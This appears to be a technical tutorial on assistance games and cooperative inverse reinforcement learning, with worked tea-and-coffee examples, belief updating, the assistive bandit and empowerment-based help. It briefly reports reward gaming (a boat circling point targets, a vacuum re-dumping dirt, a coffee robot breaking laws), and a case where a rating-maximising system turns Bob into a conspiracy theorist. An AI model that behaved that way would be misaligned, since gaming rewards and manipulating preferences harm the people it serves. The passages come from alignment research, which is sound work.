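# Assistance games: helping a human whose reward function only the human knows

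## The hidden-reward problem and the concepts it needs

An assistance game is a mathematical model in which a person and an AI system work towards a shared goal that only the person knows. A single reward function represents this goal and scores both players. The AI system, here called the assistant, starts with probabilities over the possible reward functions and updates them as it watches the human act, while already helping. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gave the model the form that most later work uses, and named it CIRL. That paper and many later ones call the assistant "the robot".

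### Why nobody can write the reward down

AI designers often specify a goal and leave an optimiser to find the behaviour. In reinforcement learning, the designer supplies a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation and action, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. High-scoring behaviour is often not the behaviour people want. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) describes a boat-racing video game in which OpenAI rewarded a learning system for earning points. The system could score highly by circling the targets that gave points, without ever finishing the race. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues take a similar example from a textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, in which a vacuum robot rewarded for cleaning up dirt does best by dumping the dirt out and cleaning it up again, indefinitely.

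The optimiser worked correctly in both cases. In the doctoral thesis *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, Hadfield-Menell (2021) distinguishes such failures from ordinary engineering failures, such as a car crash that better computer vision would have prevented. Better algorithms would only make the boat circle more efficiently.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield don't think careful drafting would remove the problem, though they grant that some cases are plain drafting errors, as one might say of OpenAI's failure to reward finishing the race. They compare reward functions to contracts. An agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 looks complete, but neither party means it to hold if a hurricane wipes out the pea crop or the peas turn up rotten. Economists and lawyers have long accepted that contracts leave such gaps, because the parties can't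 foresee every contingency, drafting takes effort, and courts can't verify some of the facts that matter. Reward functions have gaps for similar reasons. Designers don't think of everything, they stop when further work seems not worth the trouble, and no known technique can turn some of what they care about into a reward. On this view, misspecification is "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) extends the argument to language models, where a complete reward function would have to score every possible output correctly for every possible input.

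*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models the harm an incomplete reward function can do. In the model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, all of which draw on limited resources, and the machine's reward function includes only some of them. The paper gives necessary and sufficient conditions under which optimising that function indefinitely drives the person's overall utility arbitrarily low. The thesis illustrates the mechanism with a coffee-making robot whose reward function ranks beverages but omits the law and the environment. To free money for fancy brewing equipment, the robot buys beans on a black market from producers who wreck the land. This improves the flavour slightly but breaks the law and harms the environment. The theorem concerns a fixed function that a machine pursues without limit, and the same paper shows that outcomes improve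 when the person can update the function over time. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that every incomplete reward function ends badly, but it does give a strong reason not to build a machine that treats one as final.

In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that we had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose giving the machine the standing task of maximising the human's reward, without specifying what that reward is. The machine's model of the world includes its initial uncertainty about the reward.

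### A small example

Suppose the human wants either tea or coffee, and the assistant has to make it. The assistant doesn't know which the human wants and gives each a probability of 0.5. The right drink is worth +1 and the wrong one −1. The assistant may ask before making anything, and the human will answer truthfully, but asking subtracts 0.1 from the reward because it bothers the human.

If the assistant just makes tea, its average reward is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0, and making coffee does no better. We need some standard terms to describe its other options and their value precisely.

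### States, rewards and policies

A *state* describes the world at one moment, including everything that affects what can happen next and how good it is. In the example, the state records whether the assistant has asked its question, whether it has an answer, and whether it has served a drink. An *action* is something a player can do in a state. A *transition function* gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and action, and a *reward function* gives a number, the reward, for taking that action in that state. The next state depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier states or actions. Problems with this property are called Markov decision processes, or MDPs.

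A *policy*, written π, is a rule that says what a player does in each state; it may name one action or give probabilities over several. To compare policies one has to add up rewards that arrive at different times, and the usual device is a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1. A reward that arrives t steps from now counts for γᵗ times its size, so that with γ = 0.9 a reward of 1 that is three steps away counts for 0.729. The *value* of a state s under a policy is the average of the discounted sum

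V(s) = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + γ R(s₁, a₁) + γ² R(s₂, a₂) + … ],

where play starts in s₀ = s, and E stands for the average over everything that chance may bring. There is a matching number for single actions:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × (average value of the next state).

Q includes both an action's immediate reward and the later rewards it leads to. In the drinks example, asking the question has an immediate reward of −0.1, so a player who looked only one step ahead would never ask it.

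### Hidden state, prior and belief

So far the player sees the whole state. In a *partially observable* Markov decision process, or POMDP, part of the state is hidden, and the player gets observations whose probabilities depend on the hidden part. A single observation rarely determines what the hidden part is, so a good policy has to use everything the player has seen and done. The number of possible histories grows exponentially with the length of play, so the policy has to cover a very large number of cases.

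A *belief* is a set of probabilities over the hidden part of the state, given all observations so far. The belief before any observation is the *prior*. Hadfield-Menell explains a classic result in the thesis's background chapter: the player can act optimally in a POMDP using only its current belief, without remembering the history that led to it.

Beliefs change by Bayes' rule. If the hidden quantity is θ, and the observation is a human action aᴴ taken in state s, then

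new belief in θ ∝ old belief in θ × P(aᴴ | s, θ),

where ∝ means "in proportion to", and dividing by the total makes the new probabilities sum to one. The last factor is how likely a human with parameter θ would be to act that way. It comes from the *human model*, the assistant's assumption about how people behave for each θ. In the example the human model is simple: asked a question, a tea drinker says "tea" with probability 1, and a coffee drinker with probability 0. After the answer "tea" the belief in tea is therefore (0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0) = 1. If the human yawns, and tea and coffee drinkers yawn equally often, the belief stays at 0.5.

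### The definition

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define a CIRL game as a list of ingredients,

M = ⟨S, {Aᴴ, Aᴿ}, T, {Θ, R}, P₀, γ⟩.

The superscripts H and R stand for human and robot. The drinks example fills the list in as follows.

| Ingredient | Meaning | In the drinks example |
|---|---|---|
| S | the possible states of the world | nothing done yet; question asked; question answered; drink served |
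| Aᴴ | the human's actions | say "tea", say "coffee", stay silent |
| Aᴿ | the assistant's actions | ask, make tea, make coffee, wait |
| T | the probability of each next state, given the present state and both actions | each action leads to the obvious next state with certainty |
| Θ | the possible reward parameters θ | tea, coffee |
| R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) | the reward for a state and a pair of actions, given θ | +1 for making the drink that θ names, −1 for making the other, −0.1 for asking, otherwise 0 |
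| P₀(s₀, θ) | the prior over the first state and θ | nothing done yet, for certain; tea 0.5, coffee 0.5 |
| γ | the discount factor | 1, to keep the sums simple |

The semicolon in R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) separates the state and actions, which can change at every step, from θ, which stays the same for the whole game. Everything the assistant doesn't know about the human's wishes has to fit into θ, which can be much richer than a choice between two drinks. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) suggests that in a coding task, θ could be a set of test cases that the finished program should pass.

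A game begins when the first state and θ are drawn at random from P₀. Only the human sees θ. At each step, both players see the current state and choose their actions at the same time. The reward for that pair of actions is added to their shared score, each player sees the other's action, and T determines the next state.

Suppose the draw gives θ = tea. At step 0 the assistant asks and the human is silent, for a reward of −0.1. At step 1 the human says "tea" while the assistant waits. The reward is 0, and the assistant's belief in tea rises from 0.5 to 1. At step 2 the assistant makes tea, for a reward of +1. The total is 0.9, and by symmetry it is the same for a coffee drinker, while guessing averages 0. With γ = 0.9, the total for the same actions would be −0.1 + 0.81 × 1 = 0.71, because the drink comes two steps late.

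The order of moves differs between papers and can change such figures. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), the human moves first at each step, and the assistant sees that move before making its own. The human's answer and the drink then fit into a single step, which raises the value with γ = 0.9 to 0.80.

The human's policy can depend on θ and on the shared history, which is everything both players have seen, while the assistant's policy can depend only on the shared history. The *optimal policy pair* has the highest expected score, averaged over the prior. A *best response* is the policy that scores highest given a fixed policy for the other player. In the drinks example, the human follows a fixed policy of speaking only when the assistant asks and telling the truth. The assistant therefore faces a one-player POMDP whose hidden state is θ. Laidlaw and colleagues call this an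 assistance POMDP.

Three features of who knows what do most of the work in this definition.

Only the human observes θ, but the players share all other information, so the assistant sees the kitchen as well as the human does. This assumption is restrictive because people often know facts about the world that their assistants don't, and later models relax it.

Both players know the prior, which the assistant uses as its starting belief. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* points out that either player can compute the assistant's current belief from the prior, the moves so far and the human's policy. A human who does so can choose her actions based on what the assistant will infer from them. In practice, few people know the assistant's probabilities, and someone has to supply the prior.

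The reward measures how well the assistant does, but the assistant can't observe it while acting, because its policy takes states and actions as input and not rewards. If it could see the reward, it could make tea, look at the result, and know θ at once. With a drink to make every morning, it would then hardly need the human to tell it anything. When Laidlaw and colleagues train an assistant in simulation, the program draws θ itself, so the learning algorithm can use the true rewards to improve the policy, but the trained policy still has to act without them.

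R has no term for learning or teaching. The assistant asks its question because the answer helps it make better drinks, which raises the shared score by more than the 0.1 deducted for asking.

### Whose coffee is it?

The name CIRL comes from *inverse reinforcement learning*, or IRL. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and looks for good behaviour, whereas IRL starts from observed behaviour and looks for the reward function that the behaviour maximises. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a machine can fail to help a person if it infers her reward function by IRL and adopts it as its own. If her behaviour shows that she wants coffee, the machine would try to get coffee for itself instead of helping her get it.

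Keeping the assistant's objective fixed solves this problem. The assistant always maximises the human's reward, and only its belief about that reward changes. In the example, θ = coffee is a fact about the human. Learning it makes the assistant serve her coffee, and if the next person wants tea, the assistant needs only a new belief. IRL has another weakness that is harder to fix. It assumes that the person acts as she would if no machine were watching, which rules out most of what people do when they teach.

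The set-up resembles a problem economists have studied for decades, in which a principal, such as an employer, wants an agent, such as an employee, to act on the principal's behalf. But the resemblance is limited, because an employee has desires of her own, and the contract has to give her a reason to serve the employer's. She also tends to be the one with private information, such as how hard she works or what a job really costs. The thesis gives the example of an auto repair shop that pays its mechanics for completed repairs, which gives them a reason to mislead customers about what needs repairing. Sometimes a contract can remove the conflict. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe one for an agent who privately knows the cost of a project, is neutral to risk and has enough money. The principal sells her the project for a lump sum, and she then has every reason to run it well. In general,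 no contract removes the conflict completely, and the best available one balances the total value created against the principal's share of it.

In an assistance game, both players have the same payoff, so they have no shares to bargain over, but only the principal knows the reward function. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that misalignment in AI comes entirely from this gap in information, because designers who could characterise the correct reward function could program it in. This seems right about the model but too hasty as a claim about machines in general. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield say only that designer and machine share a goal "in principle". In practice, a machine pursues the goal in its stated reward function, and where that differs from what people value, each side does well by its own function at the other's expense. A designer therefore has to make the payoffs identical,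 whereas the definition of an assistance game assumes that they already are.

The basic assistance game also assumes a single human. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) extends it to an assistant that serves several people whose payoffs may differ widely. Each person may then gain by misleading the assistant about her preferences, which brings back the conflict of interest that economists study, this time among the people.

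### How the formulation came about

Stuart Russell and Andrew Ng set out the IRL problem around 2000, with an observer who watches but does not help. *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) added a helper. In its hidden-goal MDP, a person picks a goal from a finite list, such as a dish to cook or a computer folder to open. The assistant sees the state of the world and the person's actions but not the goal. The two take turns, and the assistant tries to maximise a reward they share. (The paper calls the person the "agent", a term economists use for the one who serves.) The model is a POMDP in which the goal is the only hidden part of the state, but it is still hard to solve in the worst case.

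The hidden-goal MDP includes the person's policy, which is missing from the CIRL list. Fern and colleagues define this policy as a fixed rule that gives the probability of each action for each state and goal. The rule need not be a good one, and it makes the person part of the environment. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues removed the policy from the problem and made the human a player who chooses it. They regard the hidden-goal model as a special case of theirs, and they think this change is crucial because a person who is part of the environment can't have a reason to teach.

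The name "assistance games" came later. Fickinger and colleagues were using it by 2020 and noted that such games are also known as CIRL games. Hadfield-Menell's thesis uses it for a wider class, with CIRL as the base case in which the objective is fixed and the human is fully informed. One chapter goes beyond the base case by considering a human who doesn't yet know whether she prefers tea or coffee and has to find out by drinking them. Laidlaw and colleagues also apply the name to the hidden-goal model, and *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) applies it to a version in which the human and assistant interact repeatedly and improve their policies as they go.

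The dominant way of training AI assistants is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), in which people compare a language model's answers, and developers fit a reward function to those judgements and then train the model to score well on it. RLHF is a kind of *two-phase reward learning*, which means any method that first fits a reward function to human feedback and then optimises it as if it were correct. In the drinks example, a two-phase method settles on tea or coffee before the assistant enters the kitchen, whereas in an assistance game the assistant enters with its belief still at 0.5 and can ask the human while it is there.

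## Choosing the hidden parameter and checking that the human knows it

In the drinks example, θ had two values and the human knew which one was hers. Anyone who builds an assistant has to decide which values θ can take, how probable each one is at the start, and whether θ can change during the game. The definition assumes that the human knows θ, but people often don't know what they want until they have tried it.

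### What θ can stand for

The simplest choice is a goal, where θ is the state the human wants to reach. *A decision-theoretic representation of assistive interfaces* (Gori, Nioche and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a computer cursor. Several targets lie on a line, and the assistant can see them but doesn't know which one the user wants. At each step the user presses left or right, towards her target with probability 1 − ε and away from it with probability ε. The assistant chooses how far the cursor moves. Every step gives a reward of −1, so both do best when the cursor reaches her target in few presses.

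Suppose the targets are at 2, 7 and 9, all equally likely, the cursor is at 5, and ε is 0.1. If the user presses right, the assistant's belief in target 2 falls from 0.33 to 0.05, and its beliefs in 7 and 9 rise to 0.47 each. Further presses from position 5 can't separate 7 from 9, because both lie to the right. If the assistant moves the cursor to 8 and the user then presses left, its belief in 7 rises to 0.82. The assistant in the example picks cursor positions by how much it expects them to reduce its uncertainty about the target.

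A goal can't express trade-offs, so designers who need them usually let θ be a list of weights on features, which are measurable aspects of an outcome. *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (De Peuter and Kaski, 2022) simulates a traveller who plans a day out from 100 points of interest. Each has a location, a visiting time, an admission price and some of 20 topics. The hidden parameter contains her interest in the topics and her tolerance for high prices, which is enough to rank every possible trip. But if she also wants to avoid stairs and the designer left stairs out, no setting of the weights can represent that preference. De Peuter and Kaski concede that a designer who doesn't have to write down a reward function still has to define a space of them, which may be difficult too. They think any method of learning rewards has this problem.

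The parameter can be richer. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest a set of program tests, and in their Minecraft experiments they use the grid of blocks that a player wants to build. Suppose a user asks for a program that sorts names. One candidate θ contains a test that requires "Émile" to appear next to "Emil", and another contains a test that requires "Émile" to come after "Zoe". Her request fits both, so the assistant can ask which order she wants. But nobody can list all the possible sets of tests and give each a probability by hand.

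People also have hidden properties that aren't preferences. Gori and colleagues divide the situation into a task, a user and an assistant, each with its own state. In the cursor example, the task state holds the cursor and the targets, the user state holds her goal, and the assistant state holds its beliefs. Each round has four turns, in which the user observes and updates her state, then acts on the task, and the assistant then does the same. In another of their examples, an assistant teaches foreign vocabulary, and the user state is her probability of recalling each word. The assistant already knows her aim, which is to know as many words as possible by a certain date. An assistant that didn't represent her memory separately might mistake forgetting a word for a lack of interest in it.

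### A prior of zero

Bayes' rule only rescales the old beliefs, so a θ that starts with probability zero stays at zero, whatever the human does.

Suppose the assistant gives tea and coffee a probability of 0.5 each, and the human wants cocoa. She reaches for the cocoa tin, which a cocoa drinker would do with probability 0.9, a tea drinker with probability 0.02 and a coffee drinker with probability 0.01. The belief in tea becomes

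(0.5 × 0.02) / (0.5 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.01) = 0.67,

and after she reaches for the tin again it is 0.80. The assistant becomes more and more confident in tea while she keeps reaching for cocoa. Had it started with 0.01 on cocoa and 0.495 on each of the others, its belief in cocoa would have been 0.38 after one reach and 0.97 after two.

The assistant's belief shows no sign of this mistake, but the probability that the assistant gave each action before seeing it does. The assistant that considers only tea and coffee gave the second reach a probability of 0.017, while the one that allows for cocoa gave it 0.35. A run of very low probabilities suggests that the true θ is missing from the prior, or that the human model is wrong.

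The software can also cause this mistake. De Peuter and Kaski's program represents beliefs by a finite sample of parameter values, so any value outside the sample has probability zero. The sample could not cover the whole space, and late in the trips they found that the beliefs about the reward had low uncertainty but large errors.

A very broad prior gives no candidate zero probability, but it can make the assistant less helpful. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) simulates a person who wants to reach one square of a grid but is hemmed in by heavy blocks. An assistant can move the blocks and tries to infer which square she wants from her movements. With the person in the centre of the grid, she succeeded in all 100 trials when the assistant considered two squares including the right one, in 55% when it considered two wrong squares, and in 50% when it considered every square. The broad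 prior therefore did no better than the wrong one. With the person in a corner, the three success rates were 100%, 92% and 90%.

In the failures, the assistant moved a block onto the true goal. The person then waited next to it, and the assistant learned nothing more. The breadth of the prior may not be the only cause. If the human model allows for waiting, a person who stands beside a block for hundreds of steps gives strong evidence about what is under it. Still, informative priors clearly help when they are right. In De Peuter and Kaski's second task, managing a shop's stock, the best policy at low levels of user effort relied on the prior alone, without involving the user. A sensible compromise is to put most of the probability on the likely values and keep some for the rest. In the cocoa example, keeping one per cent for the rest was enough.

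### Fixed, redrawn or drifting

In the CIRL definition, θ is drawn once and stays fixed for the whole game, which suits one person with a stable taste. For a hotel that has a new guest every morning, a better model draws a new θ each round, and learning algorithms with performance guarantees exist for that case. Yesterday's answer is then no guide to what today's guest wants, but the answers from many mornings show what share of guests drink tea.

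A single person's taste can also change. Suppose it flips overnight with probability 0.02, and on Monday she says "tea". The assistant's belief in tea is 0.98 on Tuesday, 0.961 on Wednesday and 0.942 on Thursday. Serving tea with belief p is worth 2p − 1, and asking first is worth 0.9. If only the present morning counts, the assistant should therefore ask when its belief is below 0.95, which first happens on Thursday. An assistant that takes θ to be fixed would never ask again. If she later said "coffee", its Bayesian update would divide zero by zero, because it had ruled out coffee on Monday.

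This kind of drift needs only a small change to the model, because the taste flips regardless of what the assistant does. Changes the assistant causes raise a harder problem, discussed below.

### When neither side knows the reward

*Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (Chan, 2017) keeps the form of the CIRL game but hides θ from both players. The human has to learn her own preferences by experience, from a reward that only she observes after each step.

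In Chan's first example, again about tea and coffee, the human's favourite drink is worth 1 and the other 0, and each is equally likely to be the favourite. She loses 0.1 if she makes the drink herself. The assistant can make a drink before she wakes up or leave her to make one. If she knows her favourite, the assistant should let her choose on the first day and make the same drink from then on.

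If she doesn't know which drink she likes, her first choice is a guess. The assistant copies the guess every day and never sees her choose again, so she gets 0.5 a day on average. If the assistant left her alone, she would learn what she likes after one drink and then get 0.9 a day. The best policy is to serve either drink on the first day, so that she learns what she likes, and let her make one on the second, so that the assistant learns it too. After that she gets 1 a day. Over 15 days, the length of Chan's experiments, the totals are 7.4 for copying, 13.0 for leaving her alone and 14.4 for the best policy.

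The human needs more help in another version, where there is no penalty for making drinks, but she expects both drinks to be worth −1 and always chooses the one with the higher estimate. Whichever drink she tries first turns out better than −1, so she never tries the other, and half the time she is stuck with a drink worth 0. A neural network that Chan trained for this case learned to serve her both drinks before letting her choose.

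The assistant's problem is still a POMDP if the human's policy is known, but the hidden state now includes her memory as well as θ. The assistant has to track what she has learned so far, and if her memory is long, the number of possibilities becomes very large.

### The assistive bandit

*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) analyses the problem in a setting simple enough for proofs. A multi-armed bandit is a standard model of learning by trial, named after slot machines. Each round, the player pulls one of N arms, each with its own unknown average reward. In the assistive version, the human suggests an arm to the assistant, which pulls that arm or another. The human then sees which arm was pulled and the reward, but the assistant never sees the reward. The measure of failure is *regret*, the difference between the best arm's average reward and that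 of the arm pulled, summed over all rounds.

Suppose first that the human knows θ but makes mistakes. Each round she suggests arm i with a fixed probability fᵢ, independently of earlier rounds, and fᵢ is highest for the best arm. The assistant pulls whichever arm she has suggested most often so far. Chan and colleagues prove that the assistant's expected regret stays below a fixed bound however long the game lasts.

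1. The assistant pulls a worse arm i at time t only if she has suggested i at least as often as the best arm.
2. By a standard bound on random counts, the probability of this is at most exp(−t(√f* − √fᵢ)²), where f* is the probability that she suggests the best arm.
3. Added up over all t, these probabilities come to at most 1/(√f* − √fᵢ)². Multiplying by what each wrong pull costs, and adding over the worse arms, gives the bound on regret.

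With two arms and suggestion probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, the bound is about 12 wrong pulls in an endless game. A player learning alone can't guarantee a finite bound, because for any bandit policy there are arms on which its expected regret grows at least as fast as the logarithm of time.

The same copying rule can fail badly if the human is learning. Suppose she knows that one arm always gives a reward of 0.5, but doesn't know that the other gives 1 with probability 0.8 and otherwise nothing. She always suggests the arm that looks best so far. After some bad luck with the better arm, she may suggest the safe one. Once the assistant agrees, they get no new evidence about the better arm, so neither ever changes and they lose an average of 0.3 a round. An assistant can prevent this by pulling every arm at ever longer intervals and otherwise following her most frequent suggestion. Chan and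 colleagues prove that average regret per round then goes to zero, provided that she suggests the arm with the best record most often.

They also trained assistants for simulated humans in games with four arms and 50 rounds. The table shows how much the assistants changed the total reward, compared with no assistant.

| How the simulated human chooses | Assistant has the right model | Assistant assumes she knows θ |
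|---|---|---|
| Best arm so far, sometimes a random one (ε-greedy) | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Same arm after a reward, another after none (win-stay-lose-shift) | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Each arm as often as she thinks it the best (Thompson sampling) | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Arms that might turn out well, with some noise (upper credible limit) | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Near-optimal learning (Gittins index) | −0.71 | −1.50 |

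In four of the five cases, having an assistant that ignored her learning was worse than having no assistant. The small loss in the last row's middle column comes from imperfect training, since the assistant could have done as well as the human alone by obeying every suggestion. After five actions by an ε-greedy human, an assistant that assumed she knew θ also assigned the true parameters less probability than the prior had.

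Win-stay-lose-shift gained the most, though it is a poor way to play alone. A human who follows it shows by her next suggestion whether the last arm gave a reward, so the assistant can work out every reward and play as if it had seen them. In general, the team can't do well unless the human's actions carry enough information about which arm is best.

Chan and colleagues used simple rules in place of real people, so these figures are weak evidence of how much real people would gain. But they do show that the assumption that the human knows θ needs checking, and the proof about copying suggests a way to check it. A human who knows θ suggests any given arm as often late in the interaction as early, whatever the assistant has pulled. If her suggestions shift after she has tried something, she is probably still learning, or her taste has changed. The assistant can detect such a shift without observing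 any reward.

If the check is inconclusive, the results suggest that it is safer to assume the human is learning. The assistant trained for an ε-greedy learner helped all four of the weaker learners, by between 0.33 and 2.13. It also gained 0.24 with a human who knew θ, though an assistant trained with the right model of that human would have gained 1.46. The exception is that it left the near-optimal learner 1.09 worse off.

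### Knowing a preference without being able to state it

An architect designing a house for new clients has a goal in mind but can't write it down as a reward function. De Peuter and Kaski study this situation, in which the person knows her reward and has biases that she may be unaware of. The assistant has to infer both while it helps, with no earlier behaviour to learn from, and they call this zero-shot assistance. (They write ω for the reward parameter and use θ for the biases.)

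Their assistant mainly gives advice. The human thinks of an action, hears the assistant's suggestion, and switches to it with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−β(Q(suggestion) − Q(own action)))).

With β = 2, she has a 0.88 probability of accepting a suggestion that she rates one point better than her own, and a 0.12 probability of accepting one that she rates a point worse. The assistant learns from both acceptances and refusals. About half of the simulated travellers had a bias that made them refuse to consider any sight more than 500 metres from their current route. An assistant unaware of this bias could take the refusal of a distant museum as evidence that the traveller dislikes museums.

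De Peuter and Kaski compared advice with several methods in which the assistant acts on its own. In the trip task, advice gave significantly better trips than any of these methods from the eighteenth interaction onward. Assistants that inferred the bias beat assistants that assumed everyone had it or that nobody did. In the stock-keeping task, the average reward was 123.7 without help and 185.5 with advice. An assistant that first watched the human and then took over earned 165.6, and one that knew the true reward and did everything itself earned 187.6.

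De Peuter and Kaski attribute much of the advantage to the human's ability to ignore bad suggestions, which depends on her recognising them. The humans in these experiments were simulated and followed the same model that the assistant used, so the results don't show how well the method works with a person who behaves differently.

### Preferences that the assistant can change

In Chan's model, θ stays fixed while the human learns it. Her preferences might also actually change, and the assistant might cause the change. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) let θ change at every step in a way that depends on the AI's actions. Their θ includes everything in the person's state of mind that affects how she evaluates things, including her beliefs and emotions.

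In their main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. In his natural state, Bob rates being shown one at −100. Seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates being shown more at +100 each. Suppose the system maximises the sum of the ratings Bob gives at each step. Over ten steps, always showing him conspiracy theories gives a total of −100 + 9 × 100 = 800. This is the best policy in any game longer than two steps, even though Bob would never have agreed to it at the first step.

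Using Bob's initial ratings throughout removes this incentive, but if he is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his reward function, it will keep him one. The same could happen with a therapy chatbot that learns from a patient who still endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. Carroll and colleagues compare eight definitions of the right objective and find that each either leads to undesirable influence or makes the system so cautious that it often does nothing.

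Neither adding θ to the state of the world nor the mathematics settles which version of Bob should judge, because with a different story the same numbers can describe a change that most people would welcome. A similar ambiguity is a problem for Chan's solution. If a human starts choosing coffee after the assistant has served it to her for a week, she may have discovered that she always liked it, or she may have acquired the taste. Her behaviour can look the same in both cases, but in the first the assistant has helped her to learn and in the second it has changed what she wants.

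Carroll and colleagues, two of whom co-wrote the original CIRL paper, remain cautiously optimistic. People manage to help friends whose wishes change without a theory of which wishes count, and Carroll and colleagues think AI assistants might reach similarly acceptable compromises. That hope is reasonable, but accepting it means giving up the idea that a single formula defines the best assistance.

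### Is a reward function the right object?

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) raise a more basic objection in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, where they doubt that a reward function can represent what even one person values. A reward function gives every outcome a number, so it can compare any two, but people sometimes can't. Someone torn between two careers may neither prefer one nor be indifferent between them. If she were indifferent, an extra £100 a year in one would settle the choice, and often it wouldn't. Rewards that depend only on the current state and action also can't express preferences about how events unfold over time. And people often construct their preferences on the spot, from reasons and values, so there may be no finished θ for the assistant to discover.

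Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that learning a reward function is suitable only for narrow tasks in which people are willing to weigh their values against each other. They think a general assistant should instead meet the standards people set for a good assistant. For the narrower technical problems, they suggest richer representations, such as utilities with several components or with intervals instead of single numbers.

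Gori and colleagues defend rewards as a modelling tool, though they are writing about computer interfaces in general and not responding to this paper. Any behaviour is optimal under some reward function, so describing a user with one does not imply that she is rational. Such descriptions have worked well for movement, speech and perception. If preferences depend on the past, the designer can add the relevant history to the state, though this makes the problem harder.

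The point about history answers the objection about time, but the point about behaviour is less convincing. If some reward function fits whatever a person does, a good fit can't show that the function captures what she values. Gori and colleagues themselves say that the difficulty is finding a unique function. Their defence works best for tasks such as pointing at a target, where Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would hardly object. It doesn't answer the objection for an assistant that helps with someone's whole life.

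### Helping without inferring a reward

Another response is to leave θ out and have the assistant try to increase the human's *empowerment*, a measure of how much her actions affect what happens. Du and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that controls several doors. A robot that tries to infer the human's goal may open the wrong door. One that maximises empowerment opens two doors that lead to different places, and leaves closed one that is too small for her and another that leads nowhere new.

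*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) defines the quantity to maximise as

E = average of Σₜ γᵗ I(aᴴₜ ; s⁺ | sₜ),

where s⁺ is a future state, and I is the mutual information, which measures how much her present action reveals about that future state. Suppose she has two buttons and presses each half the time. If each reliably opens a different door, the mutual information is 1 bit. If each opens the wrong door one time in ten, it is 0.53 bits, and if both open the same door it is 0. To estimate this in large environments, the method trains neural networks to predict future states with and without knowledge of the human's action. The assistant's reward is the difference that this knowledge makes.

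The paper also proves a link to ordinary reward. If the human is Boltzmann-rational, meaning that better actions are exponentially likelier, then for γ close enough to 1

√E ≤ (β/e) × (her average reward),

where β sets how reliably she chooses well, and e is about 2.718. More empowerment therefore raises a floor under her average reward, though the reward itself need not rise. The theorem assumes that every state is reachable and that her possible reward functions are spread evenly over all states. That is a very broad prior on θ, so the assumption that the method was meant to avoid returns in its justification.

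The experiments used Overcooked, a game in which two players prepare dishes together. A program trained to imitate human play took the human's role. In three kitchens, the empowerment assistant scored 72.0, 8.4 and 91.3, and an assistant that inferred rewards scored 60.3, 6.0 and 39.2. An assistant that acted at random scored 59.4, 6.0 and 69.3, so the reward-inferring assistant did about as well as the random one in the first two kitchens and much worse in the third. The results therefore show that empowerment works in this game, but not that it beats competent reward inference.

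Du and colleagues' grid gives a fairer comparison. With an assistant that maximised empowerment, the person reached her goal in every trial, even where goal inference had failed because its set of goals was wrong or very broad. But from the centre she needed 4.8 steps on average, against 2.6 when the assistant inferred the goal from a short and correct list. In their study with real users landing a simulated spacecraft, an approximation of empowerment that takes less compute increased the users' success.

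The drawback is that the assistant doesn't take into account which of her options the human wants. In the drinks example, it would put both tins within her reach and have no reason to make the tea. Sometimes it would oppose her. The 2024 paper gives the example of a couple who decide to have a child, which leaves them with fewer choices of holiday, so an assistant that protected their options would hinder them.

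Du and colleagues suggest combining goal inference with empowerment. When goal inference failed in their grid, the person was standing beside a block that the assistant had put on her goal. If the assistant had switched to empowerment at that moment, it would have moved the block out of her way.

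## Inferring the parameter from what the human does

Bayes' rule, by which the assistant updates its belief about θ, follows from writing one probability in two ways. The probability that the human has parameter θ and also takes action a equals the old belief in θ times the probability that such a human takes a. It also equals the overall probability of a times the new belief in θ. Setting the two equal gives

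new belief in θ = old belief in θ × P(a | s, θ) / P(a | s),

where P(a | s) is the sum of the numerator over all candidates for θ.

Counting people gives the same answer. Suppose 500 tea drinkers and 500 coffee drinkers each reach for a tin, and 88% of each group reach for the one they want, while the rest absent-mindedly reach for the other. Then 440 tea drinkers and 60 coffee drinkers reach for the tea, so someone who reaches for the tea wants it with probability 440/500 = 0.88.

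How much an action reveals about θ depends on what the human would have done if θ were different, which is why a yawn left the belief at 0.5. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* makes the general point that in assistance games the likelihood comes from the human's whole policy, not from the action alone.

### Which human model?

The simplest model of the human assumes that she always takes the best action for her θ. Under this model, if she reaches for the tea once, the assistant's belief that she wants tea rises to 1. If she wanted coffee and reached for the tea because she was half asleep, the assistant now gives coffee a probability of 0, and no later evidence can raise it.

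The usual model allows for mistakes. A Boltzmann-rational human takes action a with probability

P(a | s, θ) = exp(β Q(s, a; θ)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′; θ)),

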